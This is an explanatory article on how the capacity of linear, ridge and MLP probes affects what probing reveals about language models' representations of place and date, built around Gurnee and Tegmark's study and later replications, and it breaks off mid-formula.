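# Probe capacity and what probing shows about language models: the case of space and time

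## What a probe is and why its capacity matters

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property might be a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a review. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed for the latitude and longitude of places and the death years of historical figures. Researchers use probes because they can't tell what a language model's internal numbers mean by looking at them. There are thousands of numbers for every word, and nobody assigned them meanings. If a probe can recover a city's latitude from those numbers, then they contain the latitude in some sense.

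What a probe's success shows about a language model depends on the probe. A probe has its own weights and is trained on correct answers, so a powerful one can memorise its training examples or compute the answer itself from simpler information in the model's activations. A probe's *capacity* is the range of input-to-label mappings it can fit. Capacity depends on the probe's form and size, any penalty on its weights, and the amount of training data.

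### From a name to a score

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a name like "Ouagadougou" takes several. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer adds the outputs of two steps to a token's vector (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small nonlinear network then processes each token separately. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. In Llama-2, the family of open models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 components, depending on the size of the model. A token's vector in these models can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so researchers often take the activation at the last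 token of a name, the first position that the whole name can influence.

To build a probe, a researcher runs a few thousand names through the model, saves one activation for each, and pairs it with the known answer. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the model's weights frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on names it did not train on and reports that score, because a flexible learner can score well in training even when there is no pattern to learn. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which large networks fit both random and real labels almost perfectly in training, and only the error on unseen examples distinguishes the two cases.

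For numerical targets the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value for example i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, ȳ is the mean of the true values, and Σ is the sum over the examples. Suppose three unseen cities lie at 10°, 30° and 50°, and a probe predicts 14°, 28° and 45°. The squared errors add up to 45 and the squared distances from the mean to 800, so R² is about 0.94. Predicting the mean, 30°, for every city gives an R² of 0. Predicting the values in reverse order (50°, 30°, 10°) gives −3, and worse predictions can lower R² without limit.

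### Linear, ridge and MLP probes

A linear probe predicts with a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant:

ŷ = w·a + b

The activation a has d components, and the vector w holds one weight for each. The product w·a is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its weight, and b is the constant. A probe for latitude and longitude has two such sets of weights.

Researchers usually find the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large ones. Stack the n training activations as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and d columns, and put the n true answers in a vector y. Ridge regression picks the w that makes this quantity smallest:

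‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean "square every entry and add them up". The first term is therefore the total squared error on the training set and the second is the squared size of the weights, and λ, a number at or above zero, sets how much the second counts. (The constant b drops out if one first subtracts its average from every column of A and from y.) For λ above zero there is a single solution in closed form:

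ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, I is the d × d identity matrix, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. When there are fewer examples than components, AᵀA has no inverse, but AᵀA + λI has one for any positive λ. Gurnee and Tegmark, like most people who fit such probes, choose λ by cross-validation. They hold out part of the training data, see which λ gives the best predictions on that part, and repeat with other parts.

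An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts at least one layer of nonlinear units between the activation and the prediction. With one hidden layer of m units it computes

ŷ = W₂ ReLU(W₁a + b₁) + b₂

W₁ is an m × d matrix of weights and b₁ a vector of m constants, so W₁a + b₁ is a set of m linear probes. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, and W₂ and b₂ form another linear probe on the results. Without ReLU, the whole expression would be equivalent to one linear probe. For activations of 4,096 components and two outputs, a linear probe has 8,194 adjustable numbers, while an MLP probe with a hundred hidden units has 409,902.

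### How a score can mislead

A powerful probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model encodes. Testing on unseen examples mostly catches a probe that has memorised its training data, but not one that has learned the task itself. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that a probe is explicitly taught the task, because its training pairs every activation with the right answer. Suppose an activation preserves only the spelling of a place name. A large enough probe could learn from its labels that names in "-abad" cluster in Iran, Pakistan and India, and then do fairly well on "-abad" names it had never seen. Barez and colleagues describe a property like this as computable from the activation without being encoded in it. The same concern applies to linear probes. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026)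 acknowledges that a high R² on unseen examples does not by itself rule out an over-expressive linear map, and so refits the probe on shuffled labels as a check. Control tasks, which measure how well a probe can learn random labels, grew out of the same concern.

The opposite error is to trust a low score from a weak probe. The best-known case comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's black and white discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves and probed its activations for the state of the board. Linear probes did poorly, but MLP probes did well. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the MLP probes got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got only 26.2% wrong on a network with random weights, so a good part of the raw score did not come from what the network had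 learned.

The network seemed to store the board in some nonlinear form. Then *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether it was black or white. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) puts linear accuracy at 62–75% with the old labels and 99% with the new ones.

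The jump occurs because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. The first, s, is 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The second, t, is 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s × t = 1 and white when s × t = −1. No weighted sum of s and t equals their product, so a linear probe can fail to identify the colour even when the activations contain both. Two hidden units are enough to compute it, because s × t = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − 1.

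### "Linear" does not mean "low capacity"

Even a linear probe can achieve a lot on its own when its input has many components and it is trained on few examples, so it is not a safe choice under those conditions.

Take a toy model whose activations have two components, and two training cities. The first has activation (1, 2) and lies at 50°; the second has activation (3, 1) and lies at 10°. A linear probe with no constant and no penalty has to satisfy

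w₁ + 2w₂ = 50
3w₁ + w₂ = 10

and the weights w₁ = −6, w₂ = 28 do so exactly. Now swap the two latitudes, so that both labels are false. The weights w₁ = 18, w₂ = −4 fit the false labels exactly as well, and training R² is 1 both times. Only a city outside the training set separates the two probes. Give it the activation (1.5, 2) and a latitude of 45°: the first probe predicts 47° and the second 19°. Adding that city to the training set would end the perfect fit, since two weights cannot in general satisfy three equations.

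The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) states that if the matrix A has rank n, meaning that no training activation is a weighted sum of the others, then Aw = y has a solution for any labels y. Activations in general position (free of such coincidences) meet this condition whenever n is no larger than d. Adding a constant term lets the probe fit one more example. Yes-or-no labels are easier to fit, because the probe only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. With twice as many examples as components, a linear probe without a constant can still fit half of all possible labellings without error. An MLP probe can fit any labels on any number of examples if it has enough units. The same paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can do this for n examples.

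Probing studies do meet these conditions. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of forward-looking representations in language models, one probe had 2,625 training examples and activations of 5,376 components, and the paper warns of overfitting. Having more examples than components reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset has 39,585 places. If their latitudes were random, an unpenalised linear probe with 8,192 weights trained on them would still reach a training R² of about 0.21 on average, the ratio of weights to examples.

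A ridge penalty lowers a probe's capacity without removing any weights. With λ = 1, the toy probe predicts 37.8° and 14.6° for its two training cities instead of 50° and 10°. But the penalty does not distinguish true labels from false ones. With the latitudes swapped, the same λ leaves a smaller training error, because fitting those labels takes smaller weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of a probe's capacity unless λ and the number of training examples are also given.

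### The dispute over probes and the four claims behind it

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they tested. They warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, making its results meaningless. Language researchers were doing similar work with word and sentence vectors at the time, and within a few years they disagreed over which probe to use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the dispute. Some researchers wanted simple probes because they feared a complex one would infer features the network never uses. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues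 argued in 2020 that researchers should use the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information there is. Others proposed measuring a probe's complexity and reporting it with its accuracy.

The camps were partly answering different questions. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the right capacity depends on what the researcher wants to establish. Researchers need to distinguish four such claims in particular.

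The weakest claim is *presence*, which means that some function of the activation, however complicated, predicts the property. A powerful probe is the right tool for testing this, since restricting the probe can only hide information. But presence shows little, because a place name already fixes a latitude for anyone with an atlas. Any activation that still distinguishes one name from another therefore contains the latitude in this sense, whether it comes from the first layer or the last. In information-theoretic terms, later layers can only keep or lose information that was in the input. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because signals from the retina are enough to identify an object even though the retina does not itself recognize objects.

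*Ease of extraction* means whether a stated kind of probe can recover the information. Alain and Bengio illustrated how this differs from presence by comparing a picture of a lion with a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information as the picture, but a person could not easily recognize a lion from them. Linear probes are the usual standard of ease. There is some justification for this, because attention steps and the nonlinear networks between them both begin by taking weighted sums of the activation. But most of the computation from one layer to the next is nonlinear, so, as Ivanova and colleagues object, a linear probe does not accurately reflect what later layers can extract.

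*Layout* is the claim that activations arrange places as a map, or dates as a timeline. This claim is about the form of the mapping from activations to places or dates, so the form of the probe is the hypothesis being tested, and success with a simpler probe is stronger evidence. But even a linear probe could succeed without such a layout. A model could have a separate marker for each country, with the markers arranged without regard to geography, and the probe could learn from its training labels which latitude to attach to each.

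*Use* means that the model's later computation draws on the information when it produces its output. A probe's score can't establish this, whatever the probe's capacity, because training a probe doesn't change how the model runs. For this reason, Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use. Testing use requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and checking whether the output changes to match. Information can be decodable even when the model makes little use of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the directions that recover a concept's parent category also steer the model's choice of words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a descendant of Llama-2, the directions did relatively well at both. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, they often recovered the category with reasonable accuracy but had only a weak effect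 on what the model wrote.

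## Space and time recovered by probes of different sizes

Gurnee and Tegmark made the best-known claim that language models contain a map of the world and a timeline of history, and it depends on a comparison of probe sizes. They found that a linear probe recovers places and dates about as well as an MLP probe with over a hundred times as many parameters, and concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. Other researchers have since repeated the measurement with much smaller probes, with newer models, and with labels other than latitude, longitude and year.

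### The founding study

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six sets of names, three with locations and three with dates. They took the world's places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and dropped any whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, since a model may never have learned about obscure ones. The United States set also includes counties, towns, zip codes and colleges. For New York City, they used the city government's list of schools, churches, bridges and other points of interest. The first date set contains historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and the probe has to predict the year of death. The second contains songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and the third contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

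If one song by a band is in the training data, a probe can date the band's other songs from the band's identity alone. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore put all works by one creator in either the training data or the test data, and did the same for New York buildings in one complex, such as a university. They also changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe wouldn't read the activation of a state's name.

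Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, saved the activation at the name's last token, and fitted a separate ridge probe at each layer. R² on unseen names rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. Pythia, an older family of open models, scored well below Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on far less text (300 billion tokens against 2 trillion). Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little or no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount.

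To find out whether the information was linear, they then trained MLP probes with one hidden layer of 256 units on activations from 60% of the way through each model. These are the R² values on unseen names:

| Dataset | Names | 7B linear | 7B MLP | 13B linear | 13B MLP | 70B linear | 70B MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
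| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The MLP probe has about 128 times as many parameters as the linear probe. An activation in the 70B model has 8,192 components, so a linear probe for latitude and longitude has 2 × 8,192 weights and 2 constants, or 16,386 parameters. The MLP probe has 256 × 8,192 weights and 256 constants leading into its hidden layer, and 2 × 256 weights and 2 constants leading out, or 2,097,922 parameters. With the MLP probe, R² rises from 0.911 to 0.926 on world places but falls from 0.359 to 0.312 on New York places. Gurnee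 and Tegmark call the improvement minimal and take it as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at the very least that both are linearly decodable.

### What the MLP probe's losses mean

The linear probe's score is enough to show that places and dates are linearly decodable. The stronger conclusion that nonlinear structure adds almost nothing is justified only if the MLP probe did about as well as an MLP probe can, and the table shows that it often did not.

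An MLP probe can reproduce any linear probe. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two hidden units can pass a weighted sum through unchanged, so four of the 256 units are enough to reproduce a linear probe for latitude and longitude exactly. The best possible MLP probe therefore can't do worse on new names than the best linear one. Yet the trained MLP probes scored lower than the linear ones in nine of the eighteen comparisons, by almost 0.10 on headlines in the 7B model. A shortfall like this comes from training, either because the probe overfitted or because its settings (the learning rate, the stopping point, any penalty on the weights) didn't suit the data.

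An MLP probe's score is therefore only a lower limit on what a nonlinear probe could extract. Suppose that nonlinear structure in the 7B model's activations could raise the R² for headlines by 0.05, but overfitting lowers it by 0.15. The MLP probe would then score 0.10 below the linear one, close to the gap observed. A tighter test would keep the fitted linear probe and train the MLP only on its remaining errors, stopping when predictions for a validation set get worse.

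The pattern of gains and losses looks like overfitting. For headlines there is only one number to predict, and the MLP probe on the 7B model has 1,049,089 adjustable numbers to do it with, or about 37 for every headline in the dataset. World places, the largest dataset, is the only one on which the MLP probe wins in all three models, and New York, the smallest, is the only one on which it loses in all three. (New York locations are also the hardest to predict, which leaves a flexible probe more noise to fit, so the size of the dataset may not be the whole explanation.)

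The gains on world places are larger than they look. In the 70B model, the MLP probe reduces the unexplained share of the variance from 0.089 to 0.074, removing about a sixth of the squared error left by the linear probe. In the 13B model, it removes almost a fifth. So there seems to be some nonlinear information about location, at least where there is enough data to learn it from.

Small training sets make nonlinear probes look even worse. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to tell which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions, such as men or women, or young or elderly people. They used six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, and 300 sentences at a time. In each of 72 settings, they compared a linear probe with a one-layer MLP probe and with a kernel support vector machine, a nonlinear classifier that compares each new example with the training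 examples. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Relative to the linear probe, the median drop in AUC was 0.015 for the MLP and 0.068 for the support vector machine. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the support vector machine never did.

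This is good evidence that flexibility can lower a probe's score, but not that nonlinear structure is rare. In a third of the settings, every sentence contained a demographic word, and linear probes already score almost perfectly on such sentences, so no other probe could have beaten them. In the rest, Hai and Li mixed in neutral sentences with random labels, which no probe can predict. Their samples were also about a hundredth the size of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, where flexibility should do less harm, though the losses in the table show that it still did some.

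### Probes smaller than a linear probe

A linear probe with thousands of weights can still memorise a lot, so Gurnee and Tegmark also tested smaller probes. They computed the principal components of each set of activations, kept only the top k, and trained a linear probe on those k numbers. With k = 10, a probe for latitude and longitude has 22 adjustable numbers instead of 16,386. They computed the components without using the labels, so this step can't fit the answers.

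As k increased, the probes got the order of places and dates right well before they got the values right. Gurnee and Tegmark measured order with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranking of the predictions with the true ranking and ignores the distances between values. Suppose four cities lie at 0°, 10°, 20° and 60°, and a probe predicts 10°, 18°, 20° and 30°. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is correct, but R² is only 0.49, mainly because the prediction for the last city is 30° off.

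Gurnee and Tegmark found that rank correlation rises much faster with k than R² does, and they take this as further evidence for their view. They interpret it to mean that location and date account for enough of the variation among activations to show up in the top dozen components, but that the probe needs more parameters to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. They also noticed that the first several components mostly separate types of entity, which would explain why two or three components are not enough.

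But a gap between rank correlation and R² would appear even if there were nothing to convert. For a probe fitted by least squares, R² is roughly the square of the ordinary correlation between predictions and true values, whereas the rank correlation usually stays close to the correlation itself. If predictions and true values follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, the rank correlation is 0.68 and R² is 0.49. With a correlation of 0.95, the rank correlation is 0.95 and R² is 0.90. A model that stored latitude in plain degrees, spread over many components, would therefore also produce a rank correlation that rises early and an R² that catches up later. The gap is consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's interpretation but provides little support for it.

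The more important result is that so few components are enough to recover the order at all. The top components are the directions along which the names differ most, so location and date can't be faint traces that only a probe with thousands of weights could detect. The top components depend on the dataset, though, and in a list made up entirely of places, location is one of the main ways the entries differ. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the concentration of location and date in the top components from the statistics of which words occur together.

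*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much the components beyond the top 300 add to a linear probe's R². On Llama-2-7B, whose activations have 4,096 components, a probe for world places reached 0.88 for both latitude and longitude using all the components, and 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude using only the top 300. For the year of death of historical figures, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.76. In Pythia-2.8B, R² fell by between 0.01 and 0.03.

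The smaller probe has 602 adjustable parameters for the two coordinates, compared with 8,194 in the full probe. Without a penalty, it would reach a training R² of only about 0.01 on random labels for about 30,000 places, while the full probe would reach 0.14. The smaller probe keeps almost all of the full probe's score on the real coordinates, so the full probe's spare capacity can't explain that score.

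The 300-component probe does lose some fine detail. To measure how well the probe orders places within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated the remainders. This correlation fell from 0.35 with the full probe to 0.29 for latitude, and from 0.23 to 0.18 for longitude, so the smaller components carry some of the local ordering. Even the full probe's correlations are low. Barenholtz argues that most of what it recovers is which country a place is in, and that much of this is available from the words alone.

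A single neuron can serve as an even smaller probe. Each neuron in the small nonlinear network inside a transformer layer has two weight vectors, one for reading from the activation and one for writing back to it. Both have as many components as the activation, so either can be used as a linear probe without further training. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their trained probes, then projected the activations onto those weights and compared the results with the true places and dates. For one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, the correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books is 0.77. If this is a Pearson correlation, it corresponds to an R² of 0.59 after the best linear rescaling, compared with 0.788 for the full linear probe.

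Language-model training set these weights without fitting them to release dates, and the researchers only chose which neuron to look at. Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons to choose from, but choice alone can't produce a correlation that high. With random labels for 31,321 works, the best of 350,000 unrelated directions would have a correlation of about 0.03.

Gurnee and Tegmark treat single neurons as a lower bound on how well the model represents a date or place, and trained probes as an approximate upper bound. The lower bound is convincing evidence of decodability because it hardly depends on what a probe can learn. The upper bound is weaker because their own MLP probes did better than linear ones on world places. They investigated separately whether the model uses such a neuron, by changing the neuron's value while the model ran.

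### Axes drawn from a few examples

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, use no trained probe. They work with embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. Companies often provide these models only as an online service, so researchers get the final vector but can't see the internal activations.

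The method starts from K pairs of "seed" texts, each with one text from either end of the scale, such as a very recent speech and a very old one. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the vectors of the two texts in pair i, the axis is the sum of their differences:

d = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

The score of any other text, with vector c, is the cosine of the angle between c and the axis:

score(c) = c·d / (‖c‖ ‖d‖)

When all the vectors have the same length, this is a linear probe whose weights are proportional to the average of one group of seeds minus the average of the other. The probe needs no fitting once the seeds are chosen.

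With Google's text-embedding-004 model and two seed pairs per axis, the scores for the names of well-known places had a correlation of 0.796 with latitude and 0.941 with longitude. The squares of these correlations, 0.63 and 0.89, are the R² values that the best rescaling to degrees would give for the same places. They aren't comparable with Gurnee and Tegmark's figures, because Feuerstein and colleagues chose places mainly for their Wikipedia traffic or World Heritage status and added a few, such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, as extreme points. But a probe can't learn geography from four labelled examples, so the order must come from the embeddings.

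The method also works for dates. Feuerstein and colleagues put the US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in order, using three pairs of speeches far apart in time. They scored the result with Kendall's τ, the share of speech pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. One of Voyage AI's models reached 0.79, so about nine pairs in ten were in the right order. OpenAI's older ada-002 reached 0.59.

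Feuerstein and colleagues also tested the time axis on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025. When they picked seed days at random and sorted them into earlier and later groups, the axis ordered the other days much better than when they assigned the seeds to the groups at random, so the order of the seeds matters and a random direction isn't enough. But the axis worked only for dates between its seeds. They conclude that it follows the drift of topics over a particular period and isn't a general axis of time. Even a low-capacity probe can therefore pick up something that merely changes along with the date.

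### How the choice of label affects linearity

A linear probe can succeed or fail on the same activations depending on how the researcher defines the labels. For example, Othello discs became linearly decodable when researchers labelled them as the current player's or the opponent's instead of by colour. Places can also be labelled in different ways, and latitude and longitude are just one system.

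A forum post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, describes linear probes that predict a landmark's position in three dimensions. Take a globe with a radius of 1, and let φ be the latitude and θ the longitude. The three labels are

x = cos φ cos θ
y = cos φ sin θ
z = sin φ

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The landmarks came from Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, excluding about 7,000 of the 40,000 because the model couldn't name the right country for them. On a held-out fifth of the rest, the predicted positions were on average 535 miles from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth, or roughly a seventh of the Earth's radius.

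A linear probe's score can depend on whether it predicts globe labels (x, y and z) or map labels (latitude and longitude). Two villages in Fiji, on either side of the 180° meridian, can be a mile apart and have almost the same x, y and z, while their longitudes are close to +180° and −180°. Suppose places are spread evenly around the equator and a model's activations contain their exact x and y. The best linear probe for longitude would reach an R² of 6/π² (about 0.61), even though simple trigonometry recovers the longitude perfectly. If the activations instead contained longitude in degrees, the best linear probe would reach an R² of 0.61 for y and 0 for x.

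Linear probes can do well with both kinds of label partly because real places aren't spread evenly. Few are in the middle of the Pacific, and Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset is skewed towards English-speaking countries because it comes from the English Wikipedia. Over the longitudes where most of the places lie, each set of labels is closer to a weighted sum of the other. Activations with thousands of components can also contain several features of location at once. The post gives no corresponding error for a latitude–longitude probe on the same landmarks, so it doesn't show that a globe fits the activations better than a flat map.

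Feuerstein and colleagues think the model may represent longitude as a circle. They drew separate longitude axes for cities from Manhattan to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo, and from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The Pacific axis crosses the 180° meridian, where the labels jump from positive to negative, yet it gave the best ordering, with a τ of 0.848 against 0.788 and 0.451 for the others. But differences in how far apart the cities lie could also affect these scores, as they suggest for the weak result between Budapest and Tokyo.

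In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a linear probe could recover the coordinates of individual places, although an MLP probe was more accurate. But a linear probe predicting the distance between two places from their activations reached an R² of only 0.20.

A linear probe can fail to predict the distance between two places even when the model has a map. Suppose that the activations contained both places' coordinates exactly, measured from the centre of a round region, and that the pairs were random. Rotating the map by 180° changes the sign of every coordinate but leaves every distance the same, so distance has zero correlation with each coordinate. The best linear probe would then have an R² of 0. An MLP probe could still predict the distance, because it can approximate the squares and the square root in the distance formula.

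Dates raise a similar problem. *The Other Mind* (2025) measured how strongly certain neurons in ten open models respond to the years from 1525 to 2524. In several models the average response is lowest at one year, and in all ten it changes roughly with the logarithm of the distance from a reference year, though more clearly in some than in others. The years were written as numbers, and the names of historical figures may produce a different pattern. But if the activations for names also compress time logarithmically, a linear probe for the plain year of death is at a disadvantage over Gurnee and Tegmark's span of 3,000 years. Part of any advantage for an MLP probe would then come from undoing the logarithm, and that advantage would shrink if the probes were trained to predict the logarithm of the distance from the reference year instead.

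A linear probe's success in recovering a plain coordinate is also ambiguous. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extracts features of US location and of release date from the middle of Llama-2-7B and rotates them to make them as sparse as possible. Many of the 32 leading location features then concentrate on particular states, and the five leading time features separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A linear probe can combine location features like these to predict latitude, just as it could combine separate markers for countries.

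Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. Their comparison of linear and MLP probes doesn't distinguish such a mesh from a single direction for latitude, because a linear probe can recover latitude equally well from both. Leaving whole countries or states out of the probe's training data is a better way to distinguish them.

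### Reruns and newer models

Gurnee and Tegmark's measurements are easy to reproduce. For Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz obtained an R² of 0.87 on all held-out world places and 0.78 on year of death, compared with the published 0.88 and 0.79. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reran the New York probe on the same model and obtained an R² of 0.218, compared with the original 0.219.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ran the widest replication on other models, in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*. They fitted ridge probes for latitude and longitude to 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 models of 2025. For every model, R² was between 0.43 and 0.68 on cities the probe hadn't seen. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, R² dropped to about zero.

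These scores are well below Gurnee and Tegmark's 0.9, but they don't show that newer models have worse maps. Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities and trained each probe on about 36 of them, which is very little data for activations with a thousand or more components. The small sample may also explain why they found no improvement with model size. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest scored 0.58 and 0.45. Gurnee and Tegmark, with several hundred times as many places, saw steady gains from larger models. The replication supports the claim that location is linearly decodable in many model families, but it is too small to rank the models or to compare probes of different sizes.

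In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three more recent models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. They then probed the layers for coordinates with an MLP. They chose this probe to measure how much location information is available, and note that it doesn't test whether the information is linearly separable. The models' input also included each location, as written coordinates or in some other code, so a powerful probe could succeed by decoding that input even if the models hadn't arranged the two cities as maps.

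## Why a few linear directions can carry coordinates

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues attribute the success of small linear probes to patterns in the training text. Words for neighbouring places, or for neighbouring years, tend to occur together. A model that learns only which words occur together will therefore store places and dates in a form that a small linear probe can read. They prove this for static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and then check how far language models follow the same pattern.

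### From co-occurrence to waves

The theory starts from a table M with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in the text and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear within a few words of each other. The entry for the pair is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry for two words is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, 1 if they occur together three times that often, and −2 if they never occur together. For most pairs, the entry is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ).

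Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, learns word vectors by pulling together the vectors of words that occur together and pushing the others apart. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) proved in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that a simplified version of word2vec with d components per word learns the d leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector of M is a list of values, one for each word, that only changes in scale when multiplied by M. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues. Each component of a word's vector is the word's value in one eigenvector times the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue. When they trained both versions on Wikipedia, the simplified one learned much the same features as word2vec and did about as well on standard tests.

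The argument also assumes that the text has translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months, years or places depends only on the distance between them. January and February, for example, should have the same entry as November and December.

As a toy case, suppose the only time words are the four seasons, and that M has an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for seasons next to each other and −0.6 for opposite seasons. Give winter the value 1, summer −1, and spring and autumn 0. Multiplying this pattern by M gives winter 1 × 1 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.6, summer −1.6, and spring and autumn 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0. The pattern keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1.6. So is the pattern with spring at 1 and autumn at −1. A pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 from each season to the next has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0, so it contributes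 nothing to the vectors. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant pattern too. That leaves two components, in which the seasons lie at (0.89, 0), (0, 0.89), (−0.89, 0) and (0, −0.89). They form a circle in calendar order, although the only input was how often the words occur together.

With more words, the patterns become waves. Take many words evenly spaced around a ring, with a coordinate x that runs from −1 to 1, and consider the wave cos(kx). Multiplying by M replaces the value at each word with a weighted sum over all the words. The value at a word a distance a further along is

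cos(k(x + a)) = cos(kx)cos(ka) − sin(kx)sin(ka)

The last term cancels in the sum, because the words at distance a on either side have the same weight. This leaves the original wave multiplied by the sum of C(a)cos(ka), where C(a) is the entry for words a distance a apart. This sum is the wave's eigenvalue. For a slow wave, cos(ka) is close to 1 among the near neighbours, where C is largest, so the eigenvalue is large. For a fast wave, cos(ka) changes sign among those neighbours, so most of the sum cancels and the eigenvalue is small. The leading components of the embeddings are therefore the slowest waves.

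Real text comes close to the assumption for time words. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months and pairs of years fall off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. They averaged the entries for all pairs of months the same interval apart, and these averages predicted the individual entries with an R² of 0.87. The first four components of the month vectors matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

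### How many components a probe needs

A linear probe can add such waves together to rebuild the coordinate. On a ring,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

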